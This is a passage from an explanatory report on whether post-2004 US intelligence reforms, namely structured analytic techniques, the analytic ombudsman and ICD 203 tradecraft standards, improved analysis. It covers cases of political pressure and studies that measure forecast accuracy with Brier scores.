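Experiments have focused on the analysis of competing hypotheses, but the technique rarely appears in finished intelligence. Artner and colleagues at RAND read 63 reports from the CIA, the DIA and the National Intelligence Council, most of them from 2013 or July 2014. They found signs of a structured technique in 18. Ten used alternative scenarios, which describe several ways the future might go. Others used indicators, a key assumptions check or a set of historical comparisons. None openly used the analysis of competing hypotheses, although analysts may have used it and left it out of the final text. Almost all the managers and methodologists whom the RAND researchers interviewed said that many analysts find structured techniques too slow, especially for work with short deadlines.

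In the researchers' opinion, the reports that used techniques covered a broader range of outcomes, separated assumptions from judgments better and were more logical. Analysts who did not use them often assumed that current trends would continue. The broader range is almost automatic, because anyone who writes three scenarios will discuss more outcomes than someone who writes one forecast. The researchers also knew which reports used the techniques, and they did not check whether the reports' judgments came true. They presented the study as a pilot and advised the agencies to do larger reviews and controlled experiments.

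Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a textbook on the techniques, reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare officials for several futures, not to predict which will happen. This is a fair answer for reports that only describe possibilities, but many scenario reports also name the most likely outcome, and the accuracy of that prediction matters.

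Reviews of the research disagree about devil's advocacy. Artner and colleagues report academic studies in which it did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes left them more confident in the view under attack. A 2023 review of three techniques found experimental support for devil's advocacy and brainstorming but none for the analysis of competing hypotheses. The studies it drew on mostly tested groups making business-style predictions and decisions, where members could pool information that only some of them had. An advocate might help most in such groups and least where everyone has read the same file and made up their mind.

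The support for brainstorming also depends on how it is done. In experiments, people who work alone and then merge their lists produce more distinct ideas than the same number of people talking as a group. An institute that wants a wide list of ways a model could cause harm should therefore have staff write their own lists before the meeting.

Coulthart, who evaluated 12 core techniques, was more favourable to Heuer's method. In a 2017 article, he called it effective and its evidence base highly credible. The studies available then gave little support for that. The best known had 24 participants, and the method reduced confirmation bias only among those without experience as analysts, partly because the experienced ones showed less bias to begin with. Another had nine groups of three students, all of whom used the method, so there was no control group. In an experiment with analysts at military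 intelligence centres, published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing improved accuracy markedly in one of two trials and barely at all in the other. The trial of 50 analysts came after Coulthart's article.

### Heuer's defence and the reply

In 2010, members of an online discussion group for intelligence teachers suggested testing the analysis of competing hypotheses experimentally. Heuer asked whether people could rely on common sense instead. It seemed obvious to him that weighing the inconsistent evidence would generally improve analysis, and that starting from several hypotheses would work better than starting from the pros and cons of one. He also doubted that an experiment could reproduce how agencies use the technique. If an experiment did not reproduce that use exactly, he wrote, he would be inclined to ignore the result and "stick with my common sense judgment".

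Mandel and Tetlock reply that most good ideas fail when tested, and that a man who warned analysts against trusting their intuitions should have applied the warning to his own. They also argue that the techniques can do harm, because a multi-step procedure with vague instructions gives analysts many chances to be inconsistent and may leave them more confident than their reasoning justifies.

Heuer's claim about inconsistent evidence has held up badly, both in the experiments and in the arithmetic of the Norland matrix. His claim about starting from several hypotheses is still largely untested, because experimenters usually supply the hypotheses. Dhami, Belton and Mandel, for example, gave every analyst the four tribes. This leaves out part of what went wrong over Iraq, where analysts did not take a second explanation seriously. The little evidence on starting from several hypotheses comes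 from a study of 27 junior engineers, in which those who used Heuer's technique did not consistently think of more hypotheses than those who used other methods.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel also answer the complaint that laboratory tasks are unrealistic. They argue that real problems are harder because evidence can be missing, unreliable or deceptive, and they see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. This is persuasive for the scoring rule, which does not become more logical when the evidence gets worse, but less persuasive for the matrix as a record. Twelve traits on a sheet of paper are easy to keep in view. A matrix might help more when an analyst has to keep track of 200 reports over a year, but nobody has tested this.

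Mandel and Tetlock raise another objection, which applies to training against bias in general. Agencies warn analysts about overconfidence as if every error ran in that direction. Suppose that events an analyst calls 80 per cent likely happen 90 per cent of the time. The analyst is underconfident, and a warning against overconfidence might lead them to say 70 per cent next time, an estimate that is less accurate and less useful to an official. Studies have found underconfidence among intelligence analysts. Similarly, repeated warnings about confirmation bias may lead analysts to second-guess sound conclusions. Mandel and Tetlock offer this as a hypothesis and have not shown that the warnings have this effect. Still, it is a good reason to measure which way people err before training them to correct for it. An AI institute that taught its evaluators only to distrust reassuring test results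 could end up with false alarms.

*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's own journal, makes a different criticism, that Heuer and Pherson blame failures on emotion and psychological bias and overlook errors of logic. An unbiased analyst who followed the instructions for the Norland matrix would still get the wrong answer.

### Joining the techniques to forecasting

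A May 2026 RAND proposal might bring the two sides closer. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro propose that analysts keep techniques such as scenario planning and red-team analysis and combine them with forecasting methods, including carefully worded questions and numerical probabilities. They present forecasting as an addition to established tradecraft, which should make it easier for agencies to accept.

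RAND has also developed a version of this with Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes a five-step method that brings together project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results. The example question is how the AI field will change now that companies sell AI agents as desktop products. Participants look for factors that are both important and uncertain, because forecasts about these are the most valuable.

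In a combined method, experts discuss what could happen and forecasters estimate how likely each possibility is. A scenario in which criminals widely use AI agents for fraud could become a question such as "Will police in at least five countries report such a case by December 2027?" Analysts could then check the answer and calculate a Brier score for the forecast, which they cannot do for a scenario alone. The scores would let an agency compare teams that used a technique with teams that did not, on real questions and over several years. Heuer's defenders say laboratory experiments cannot provide this kind of test.

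## The analytic ombudsman and protection from political pressure

Structured techniques and forecasting scores can help only analysts who are free to report what they find. Suppose a CIA analyst writes that Norland will probably test its missile, and a manager changes "probably" to "could" because the White House has just praised Norland's restraint. The analyst needs someone outside the chain of command to complain to. Congress provided for such a person in section 1020 of the 2004 Act, and the ODNI set out the procedure in ICD 203.

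### From complaint to inquiry

Analysts outside the ODNI must normally start with their own agency's procedures. The CIA has an Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity, a post that Congress wrote into law in December 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity*, the CIA director chooses the ombudsman from current or former senior officers. Any employee can complain to the ombudsman about politicization, bias or poor tradecraft, and the ombudsman surveys the staff about objectivity every year.

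If the agency's procedures don't resolve the complaint, or the analyst doubts that they would keep it confidential, the analyst can go to the ODNI's ombudsman. The ombudsman can counsel the analyst, arbitrate between the analyst and the manager, make recommendations, open an inquiry, and take on problems that involve several agencies. The office follows the standards of the International Ombuds Association, which include informality, so it does not work like a court.

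The ombudsman cannot restore the word "probably" to the Norland report. Neither section 1020 nor ICD 203 gives the ombudsman power to correct or withdraw a report, discipline a manager, or stop that manager from giving the analyst a bad evaluation. Nobody has to accept the ombudsman's recommendations or agree to an interview. The ombudsman reports to the ODNI's deputy director for mission integration, who works for the Director. ODNI requires the ombudsman to operate independently and hold no other post in the office, but the ombudsman still works under the Director when handling a complaint about the Director.

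The ombudsman must work confidentially so that analysts can complain without fear of reprisal. Confidentiality does not cover significant misconduct or violations of law or ethics, and ICD 203 leaves unclear whether those exceptions could expose the analyst or only the reported conduct. This matters because Congress made independence from political considerations a legal requirement in section 1019, so the most serious complaints are the most likely to involve a violation of law. Confidentiality also gives an analyst little protection when only three people saw the draft, since the others could easily guess who complained.

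Many analysts did not know the ombudsman system well enough to use it. In a 2021–22 survey that ODNI has released, 63 per cent of respondents across the intelligence community knew the role of their own agency's ombudsman, and 88 per cent of those knew how to contact the ombudsman, so only about 55 per cent knew both.

### Reports on the 2020 election

The best-documented case began in 2020, when analysts at several agencies were writing about Russian and Chinese attempts to influence the American presidential election. Some complained to their managers that officials were delaying and distorting their work, and almost all later said that complaining achieved nothing. They went to their agencies' ombudsmen, three of whom took the complaints to Barry Zulauf, the ODNI's ombudsman from 2018 to 2021. In October the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee also asked Zulauf for an independent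 review. Zulauf and a deputy, Christie Rapetti, gathered emails, interviewed analysts and senior officials, and sent the committee a report on 6 January 2021.

Zulauf concluded that politicization had come from above and from below, and tied most of the episodes to a particular standard.

| What Zulauf reported | Standard violated |
|---|---|
| The acting Director held up a May 2020 memo for weeks, and it underwent apparently political editing | Timeliness; explaining changes of judgment |
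| Managers slowed reports on Russia that they thought customers would not welcome, according to the analysts | Timeliness |
| Analysts on China seemed reluctant to put their work forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies | Independence from political considerations |
| CIA managers tried to suppress alternative views about China | Analysis of alternatives |
| Analysts used "influence" and "interference" inconsistently and did not explain the terms | Sources; uncertainty; clear argument |

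Zulauf considered a set of talking points from March 2020 the most egregious case of pressure from above. Officials had prepared them for Bill Evanina, the government's head of counterintelligence. Analysts warned that the text differed from the agencies' views, but the main drafters, who were not analysts, did not take full account of the warning. Zulauf never found anyone who admitted to writing the talking points. Later that year the new Director, John Ratcliffe, insisted on adding material about China to an August assessment, knowing that analysts disagreed. He said, "I know my conclusions are right, based on the intelligence that I see."

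In one case of pressure from below, CIA managers pressed colleagues at the National Intelligence Council to withdraw their support for a paper giving alternative views on China's possible influence activities. Two senior officers at the council had written the paper in October. Some of the colleagues were on loan from the CIA and would have to go back to work there. The council published the paper anyway.

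Zulauf traced much of the dispute to a lack of shared definitions. In 2017 the council had issued a list of definitions for Russian influence efforts, but nobody had written one for China, so the two groups of analysts used the same words and confidence levels in different ways. Officials asked why similar activities by the two countries led to reports of different strength. ODNI leaders then tried to make the reports more consistent, often without explaining their edits, and the analysts saw the edits as political. Zulauf thought some of the edits were probably justified. He also thought that analysts who remembered the pressure before the Iraq war may have fought so hard to prevent a repeat that they lost some of their own objectivity.

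Zulauf had also asked the ODNI's product reviewers to grade reports from January to October 2020 against the tradecraft standards in the usual way. They found no lack of objectivity and no politicization. Zulauf did not think this ruled out politicization, because the signs of it would be in the editing and coordination behind the finished text. An official can hold back a memo for weeks and move its main point down the page, and the memo can still describe its sources well and argue clearly. An AI institute that copied only the grading would miss this kind of interference too.

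Zulauf's evidence has limits. Zulauf did not interview Richard Grenell, the acting Director who delayed the May memo, or Grenell's staff, because they had left the ODNI and were no longer under the ombudsman's authority. No ODNI official said that the edits had an explicitly political purpose, and much of the report records what analysts believed about other people's motives. The evidence for the delays is stronger because Zulauf had emails that documented them.

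### What followed the report

Zulauf and Rapetti told Ratcliffe in person that, in their view, he and other leaders had broken the law and ICD 203. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter ready in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Ratcliffe instead sent the report to Congress unchanged and accepted its recommendations, which included putting instructions to analysts in writing, setting out disagreements in finished reports, and forbidding back-channel intimidation. Ratcliffe's successor, Avril Haines, also accepted the findings, and the ODNI added lessons on politicization to its course for new analysts.

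Ratcliffe also gave Congress his own account on 7 January, saying that analysts who held an alternative view about China had faced "undue pressure" (The Washington Times, 2021). The newspaper attributed the faults Zulauf found to analysts' bias, but it omitted that Zulauf had also described pressure from Ratcliffe's own office.

Haines made the two views of China public in March 2021 by declassifying ODNI's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021). The agencies jointly concluded that China did not try to affect the result. The national intelligence officer for cyber dissented, judging that China had taken some steps to undermine Trump's re-election. The report showed readers both the majority view and the dissent, which is how the standards are meant to work. In July 2026 President Trump reopened the question in a televised address and released raw reports to support the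 claim that China had interfered.

### Venezuela and the removal of an acting chair

In January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, White House homeland security adviser Stephen Miller asked whether a criminal gang called Tren de Aragua was invading the United States on the orders of Venezuela's government. Curlee, who passed the question to the National Intelligence Council as an official at the National Security Council, writes that it closely matched the legal condition for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, a wartime law. The intelligence council concluded that the gang had not entered the country at the direction of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president.

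That answer weakened the administration's case in court. According to Curlee, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the assessment. The acting chair refused, and Gabbard had him escorted out of the building. She fired two senior analysts over the assessment in May 2025.

Gabbard denounced the finding, and the administration describes its actions as restoring objectivity. She also moved the council from the CIA to her own headquarters, which a spokesperson said would "end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community", according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The CFR article and Curlee's both describe the firings as a response to the assessment. Curlee is a critic of the administration, but is not the only source for the order of events.

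A request to rethink a judgment is not always improper. Zulauf wrote that a Director has the same right to an analytic conclusion as any other employee, if the intelligence supports it, and Ratcliffe argued that senior leaders' questions are not in themselves politicization. The ICD 203 rule on explaining changes of judgment suggests a test for such requests. A leader who wants a different answer should be able to offer new information or reasoning. Curlee describes no new evidence behind the request to the acting chair. Even if there was new evidence, the leader could have recorded a dissent instead of dismissing the person who disagreed.

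### Old judgments under new management

Also in 2025, Ratcliffe, by then director of the CIA, had the agency re-examine the intelligence agencies' assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. The reviewers criticized the agencies for setting too short a schedule, restricting access to the intelligence too tightly, and including the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump, over the objections of senior analysts.

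Two of these complaints closely match ICD 203. Analysts who cannot see the relevant intelligence cannot use all available sources, and a dossier of doubtful claims raises the question of how well a report describes the quality of its sources. Curlee, who opposes how Ratcliffe used the review, agrees that it identified real problems. But these faults in the process do not make the assessment's conclusion false, and the Senate intelligence committee had already examined the assessment and endorsed it with bipartisan support, including from Marco Rubio, now Secretary of State.

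The greater dispute is about the events surrounding the review. Ratcliffe denounced the assessment in the press as corrupt, and the FBI interviewed John Brennan, who led the CIA in 2016, in a criminal investigation. If a tradecraft error can lead to a grand jury, analysts have strong reason to avoid politically sensitive subjects and little reason to admit mistakes that a reviewer finds.

Months later the CIA withdrew or revised the 19 reports that it said lacked objectivity. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* explains that the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the intelligence community, selected them after reviewing hundreds of CIA products. The CIA called the decision a correction to remove bias and posted redacted versions of three of the reports. Several former officials who read the three questioned the agency's grounds. An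 outside panel can notice a bias that insiders share, but one that advises the president is badly placed to decide whether reports are independent of the president's politics.

### Did an ombudsman act?

Curlee's detailed account of the Venezuela affair does not mention an ombudsman's inquiry, though there may have been a confidential one. The relevant congressional committees should know whether anyone complained, because the Director must send them a yearly report listing every product that analysts have taken to the ODNI's ombudsman. A complaint made in May 2025 should have appeared in the report due on 1 February 2026.

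The CIA's ombudsman has at least carried out the yearly survey. The number of employees who say they worry that political influence is undermining objective analysis has risen significantly since Trump's return, according to a July 2026 article in The Atlantic quoted by Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026). The agency has not published the results, and the article relied on people familiar with them. The survey is voluntary and the number of respondents is unclear, so part of the rise could come from more people replying.

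In 2026 the ODNI's acting Director, Bill Pulte, fired the head of mission integration, who supervised both the ombudsman and the product reviews, so one dismissal affected both of the ODNI's main safeguards. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that Pulte removed about 50 career and political staff in less than a week in June. Myre (2026) reports in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* that critics think the president is dismantling much of what the government built after the attacks of 2001.

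### Amendments since 2004

Congress has changed these safeguards several times. The table draws mainly on the notes to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Director briefs Congress on the yearly product reviews instead of sending a written report |
| 2020 | The CIA's ombudsman becomes a statutory post |
| 2022 | Agencies must train analysts in ICD 203 every year, and the Director must report yearly on complaints |
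| 2024 | The deadline for the briefing moves from 1 December to 1 February |
| 2025 | Congress adds a yearly survey on objectivity and drops the briefing on product reviews |

Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed the survey. Under the version in the committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the head of each agency would survey its staff and send the results to the intelligence committees. This would extend a practice close to that of the CIA's ombudsman to the whole intelligence community.

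Cotton also proposed a change to the training, which the committee described as instruction on "avoiding political bias". Current law does not include those words. It requires agencies to give analysts stand-alone training that includes how to report bias, politicization or a lack of objectivity. This will teach analysts where to take a complaint, which the 2021–22 survey suggests many did not know, but the law does not require training on how to avoid bias in their own work. The training requirement and the yearly report on complaints both lapse in December 2027.

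The same law of December 2025 ended the Director's duty to brief Congress on the product reviews. The reviews continue, and ICD 203 still mentions findings for Congress, but the Director can now rewrite that part of the directive without breaking any law. Congress gained a survey of what staff think about objectivity but gave up its guaranteed view of how well the reports met the standards. The survey may detect political pressure better than the reviews, since in 2020 the product reviewers found nothing while complaints exposed a serious problem. But a survey cannot show whether analysts describe their sources properly, and the reviews were the only regular check on that across all the agencies.

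The Senate Intelligence Committee has proposed a bill that would write ICD 203 itself into law. It approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026 and explained it that August in *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). If the bill passes, a Director could no longer weaken the standards by signing a new directive, but improving them might also become harder. For example, if Congress copied the likelihood scale into the statute, adding a term for risks below 1 per cent could take another act of Congress.

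The committee's explanation of the bill does not mention the ombudsman. The bill would require agencies to tell the intelligence committees when they refer current or former employees for criminal investigation. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, tried to add whistleblower protections that the committee had supported in earlier years, but lost 8 to 9 along party lines.

### Rules for analysts, power for their superiors

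All nine tradecraft standards describe what an analyst should write. An official who suppresses a report breaks at most the timeliness standard, and one who fires its author breaks none. Curlee likewise contrasts analysts, whom the rules bind, with the leaders who suppress their work. The remedy for a breach is also weakest against the most powerful offenders. An ombudsman who finds that a junior manager has changed "probably" to "could" can appeal to the head of the agency, but has no one inside the agency to appeal to if the head made the change.

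Complaints also take time. In March 2005, three months after the 2004 Act passed, a general in Baghdad sat down at Curlee's laptop and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. He was due to speak to the president within the hour, and Curlee, then a junior analyst, printed the result as he was told. No inquiry could have finished before that call. Zulauf's careful report reached the Senate two months after the election that the disputed assessments were about.

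Curlee proposes giving the ombudsman protections like those of an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. The ombudsman would report directly to the intelligence committees, and a Director could remove the ombudsman only after written notice. The ombudsman would also review any removal of the council's chair. These changes would address the weakness that Zulauf's resignation letter illustrates. The 2020 inquiry reached Congress intact partly because a Director whom it criticized showed restraint. The changes would not protect analysts who complain. In 2025 Wyden proposed an amendment requiring the CIA director to follow rules submitted to the intelligence committees when dismissing staff, with an exception for threats to national security. The committee rejected that amendment too, by 8 votes to 9.

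A defender of the present arrangement could answer that presidents appoint Directors to lead, and that an ombudsman who is hard to dismiss might shield biased analysts. Zulauf's findings about the China analysts make this a fair concern. It is a better argument against giving the ombudsman power over reports than against job security, because an ombudsman who can only investigate and publish findings does little harm by being wrong.

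Another of Curlee's proposals, which depends less on anyone's courage, would require an agency that withdraws or substantially revises a report to give its reasons in writing, preserve the dissents and send both to the intelligence committees. Directors could still overrule their analysts, but they would leave a record. Under such a rule, the CIA would have had to explain each of its 19 withdrawals. Congress would still have to act on these records, and the party-line votes on Wyden's amendments suggest that it might not. However, control of Congress can change, and The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say* reports that Democrats are preparing inquiries. With written reasons and preserved dissents, they would not have to rely only on the recollections of people who have lost their jobs.

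## Did the reforms make intelligence judgments more accurate?

An analyst who is free from pressure or follows all nine tradecraft standards can still be wrong. Finding out whether the reforms improved intelligence judgments requires comparing the judgments with what later happened. According to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), most intelligence organizations do not track how their forecasts turn out, so they do not know how accurate the forecasts are or which way they tend to err.

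### How to score a forecaster

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose an analyst gives ten events an 80 per cent chance and eight of them happen. Each of the eight adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the other two adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 1.60, so the average is 0.16. An analyst who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

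The analyst in this example is perfectly calibrated, because events given an 80 per cent chance happened 80 per cent of the time. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster can be useless. Suppose Norland tests a missile in 30 months out of 100. A forecaster who says "30 per cent" every month is perfectly calibrated but never helps an official see when a test is more likely. A better forecaster says 60 per cent in 40 of the months, 24 of which have a test, and 10 per cent in the other 60, six of which have one. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but can identify the months when a test is more likely. Researchers call that ability discrimination.

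Someone can also have perfect discrimination and poor calibration. A forecaster who said 60 per cent before every month with a test and 40 per cent before every month without one would always be on the right side of 50, but would be badly underconfident because the events they called 60 per cent likely would always happen.

The Brier score combines these qualities by taking the spread of the outcomes, subtracting discrimination, and adding calibration error. If events happen with frequency *b*, the spread is *b*(1 − *b*), which here is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Discrimination is the average squared difference between *b* and the frequency of events at each probability the forecaster used. Calibration error is the average squared difference between each of those probabilities and the frequency of events at that probability.

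| Forecaster | Spread of outcomes | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Says 60% or 10% | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Timid: says 60% or 40%, always on the right side | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Calibration errors are easier to fix than a failure to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If a forecaster makes that distinction well but is too cautious, an official who knows this can read 60 per cent as near certainty and get almost perfect forecasts. No such adjustment can produce a warning from a forecaster who gives every event a 30 per cent chance.

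Comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions is unfair because outcomes vary more in some sets than in others. If an event happens 2 per cent of the time, a forecaster who always says "2 per cent" will score about 0.02 without knowing anything else about it.

### What a proper test would need

To compare analysis before and after 2004, researchers would need reports from both periods on the same kinds of question. Readers would turn each verbal forecast into a probability, other people would establish what happened, and the researchers would score the forecasts against the outcomes. Events may have been easier to predict in one period than in the other, so the researchers would also have to allow for difficulty. They could score a simple rule, such as "nothing will change", on the same questions and measure how far the analysts beat it in each period.

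Comparing agencies that followed the rules with agencies that did not would avoid that problem, but the ODNI issued ICD 203 to all of them at once.

Either test would need many forecasts, because luck strongly affects any single score. A well-calibrated forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 four times in five and 0.64 otherwise, which gives an average of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.24. By the usual statistical conventions, researchers would need about 2,300 forecasts from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.02, and more if many forecasts came from the same reports.

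Marcoci and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no one had yet tested whether ICD 203 improves analysis. None of the accuracy studies described below compares the periods before and after 2004, or agencies with and without the rules.

Older reviews of accuracy don't provide a baseline either. Riehle describes one from 1951, in which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. It counted 25 as correct, three as wrong and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". However, the committee had failed to foresee the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the North Korean invasion of 1950, and a review that scores only written forecasts will miss failures of that kind. The reviewers also admitted that they had sometimes worded their judgments equivocally, which left a wide margin for error.

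From 1955, American officials tried to work out what they called their batting average. Abbot Smith, Sherman Kent's deputy, set out to count the right and wrong judgments in past estimates but found it impossible, partly because many estimates were too vague to check and partly because analysts often couldn't find out what a foreign government had really decided.

### The data on thousands of products

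Fingar (2008) made the boldest claim that the reforms worked. In *Remarks and Q&A by the Deputy Director of National Intelligence For Analysis*, a conference speech in Orlando, he said that "we've now got data on thousands of products" and that, in aggregate, the agencies were getting better.

Just before citing the data, Fingar had explained that teams of ODNI staff and contractors were applying the new standards to agencies' reports, so the data measured compliance with the standards rather than outcomes. Some of the improvement may have come from analysts learning what graders reward. The government had begun grading only in 2006, so there were no grades from before the reforms to compare with. Fingar's other evidence was about confidence in the intelligence, such as the president's willingness to spend up to an hour a day with his briefers. Fingar acknowledged that such examples were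 not definitive proof.

Most later official evidence also concerns compliance with the standards rather than the accuracy of judgments. In 2010 Robert Cardillo, then head of analysis at the DIA, reported that the agency's products were steadily improving as measured against ICD 203. The DIA Office of Inspector General (2023) evaluated the agency's tradecraft programmes to learn whether they followed the directive and other rules.

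Richard Immerman, who ran the ODNI's standards office, wrote in 2011 that "a small set of studies" seemed to show a correlation between outstanding tradecraft and accuracy, but Marcoci and colleagues could not get access to the studies. Even a real correlation would not show that the standards made judgments more accurate, because able analysts may both write better reports and make better judgments.

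The other exception is a check the ODNI made while evaluating the Office of Naval Intelligence. According to Riehle, 87 per cent of the whole community's judgments about the future "tested accurate" in a declassified 2016 report, against about 56 per cent for the naval office. But 45 per cent of all the judgments were unclear. The percentage of correct predictions also ignores how probable the analysts said each event was, and an agency can raise it by predicting only easy cases. The evaluators did not try to show a trend over the years, so even a good figure would not show whether the reforms had helped.

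Fingar said in his speech that some agencies were only then setting up their own grading programmes and that all would have one by the end of 2008. Because the agencies started at different times, a researcher with access to the classified reports could run a better test by checking whether accuracy rose in each agency after its grading began.

### Canadian forecasts

The most detailed public evidence on the accuracy of real intelligence comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian unit's reports written between March 2005 and December 2011. The unit's analysts attached numbers to their phrases, as in "very unlikely (1/10)", so the researchers did not have to guess what the words meant. Subject experts determined whether each event had happened.

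The forecasts were very good. The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. The variance of outcomes was 0.240, discrimination was 0.182 and calibration error was 0.016, so the forecasts accounted for about three quarters of the variance (0.182 / 0.240). Forecasts by the best political experts in a well-known study by Philip Tetlock accounted for about a fifth, although on different questions.

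The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were typically underconfident by about 11 percentage points on harder forecasts and 4 on easier ones, and by more on questions that mattered more to policy. Still, few of their forecasts fell between 40 and 60 per cent, so they were not simply playing safe.

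Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the events were too loosely defined to say clearly whether they had happened. Including these with partial scores raised the Brier score to 0.090. About 16 per cent of forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number, and counting each of those as 50 per cent gave a score of 0.097. The main result holds, but even a unit that recorded its probabilities produced many forecasts that nobody could score properly.

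These results provide little evidence on whether the American reforms worked. According to an article by Mandel in Policy Options, Barnes had directed the unit and introduced its standards, including the numerical scale. The unit might have been accurate because of those standards, or because it had good analysts and a demanding manager, and there are no scores from before the standards to compare. The comparison with Tetlock's experts is also loose, because the unit's questions may have been easier. One published example is a forecast that neither of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months, which an attentive newspaper reader might also have got right.

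A second study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them after translating verbal probabilities into numbers. As in the first study, calibration and discrimination were very good, and the forecasts were underconfident.

Underconfidence is also easy to correct in principle. In the 2014 study, Mandel and Barnes made every forecast more extreme by replacing the original probability *f* with *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ), and they found that *a* = 2.2 worked best. A forecast of 75 per cent becomes about 92. The typical distance from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. However, they chose *a* using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones.

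Another version used only the unit's own scale, which turned 9/10 into 10/10 and 1/10 into zero. That might suit routine political forecasts but would be reckless for forecasts of catastrophes. An official would read "no chance" where the analyst had meant one in ten, and the average score would barely reflect the lost information until a disaster happened.

### Reports against a prediction market

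In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the two methods on the same questions. They took 99 forecasts from 41 finished intelligence reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. The reports expressed the consensus of leading experts from several agencies, and people in the field widely considered them high quality.

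The researchers turned each forecast into a question. For example, a warning that one group's clash with another could lead to "widespread fighting" might become a question about whether a clash would kill at least 100 people within a week. Five experienced analysts then read the reports and estimated the probability that each report implied, ignoring their own opinions. Meanwhile, the questions went onto a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where participants traded shares in outcomes using points instead of money, and the market price served as the forecast.

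On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth than the probabilities readers inferred from the reports. For an event that happened, that is roughly the difference between a forecast of 60 per cent and one of 71 per cent. Reading the reports did not, on average, make the readers' own forecasts more accurate. When readers changed their minds in the opposite direction to what the report implied, they tended to be right.

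Stastny and Lehner compared each reader's estimate with the market price on the day the reader submitted it, so market participants could use news that had come out since the report. To allow for this, the researchers also asked readers for a probability that took later events into account. A more basic problem is that the numbers came from readers rather than the report's authors, so some of the error comes from readers guessing what phrases like "more at risk" meant. But officials have to make the same guesses, so the result is a fair measure of what reports convey, even if it underrates what their authors knew.

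The market's advantage shows that a fairly cheap method could improve on careful, coordinated analysis written years after the ODNI issued its standards. It does not show that the reforms failed, because reports written before 2004 might have been even less accurate.

### Forecasting tournaments

The intelligence community's forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015 directly tested ways of improving forecasts, and trained volunteers working in teams did clearly better than untrained people working alone. The volunteers were slightly overconfident, by about 3 per cent, and training and teamwork together cut that to about 1 per cent. Their accuracy and confidence rose as more information arrived.

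The tournament volunteers and the Canadian analysts answered different questions, so the analysts' better score (0.074, against an average of 0.136 even for the trained teams) doesn't show that they were more skilled. The tournaments are more useful for showing which practices help, and those practices can be taught. However, none of the volunteers had to persuade a minister or get five agencies to approve a text, and Mandel and Tetlock caution that methods that work in a tournament may work less well in an agency.

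### Underconfident analysts and overconfident officials

Other people in national security err in the opposite direction. In 2025 Jeffrey Friedman, one of the researchers who measured how much accuracy is lost by rounding probabilities, studied about 2,000 national security officials and found them strongly overconfident. The political experts Tetlock studied were overconfident too.

Part of the explanation is probably that analysts can choose what to forecast. An analyst writing a report can leave out an event they know little about, or say only that it "could" happen, which researchers cannot score. Someone answering a survey has to give a probability for every question. The Canadian analysts were also on the right side in 94 per cent of their forecasts, so for them to be overconfident, their average confidence would have had to exceed 94 per cent.

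Difficulty does not explain everything, however. People are usually more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, but the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on the harder ones. Mandel and Barnes think this reflects a professional norm of caution that becomes stronger when a question is difficult or important. Unlike survey participants, analysts are accountable for what they report.

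Coordinating reports among many offices could also make an agency's forecasts too cautious, even if every analyst is well calibrated. Suppose three analysts each have a different piece of evidence that Norland will test its missile, and each puts the chance at 70 per cent. Because their evidence is independent, the right figure is higher than 70, but a report that averages their estimates will still give 70. This is one reason why researchers in the tournaments could improve averaged forecasts by moving them closer to 0 or 100 per cent.

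### Riehle's three tests

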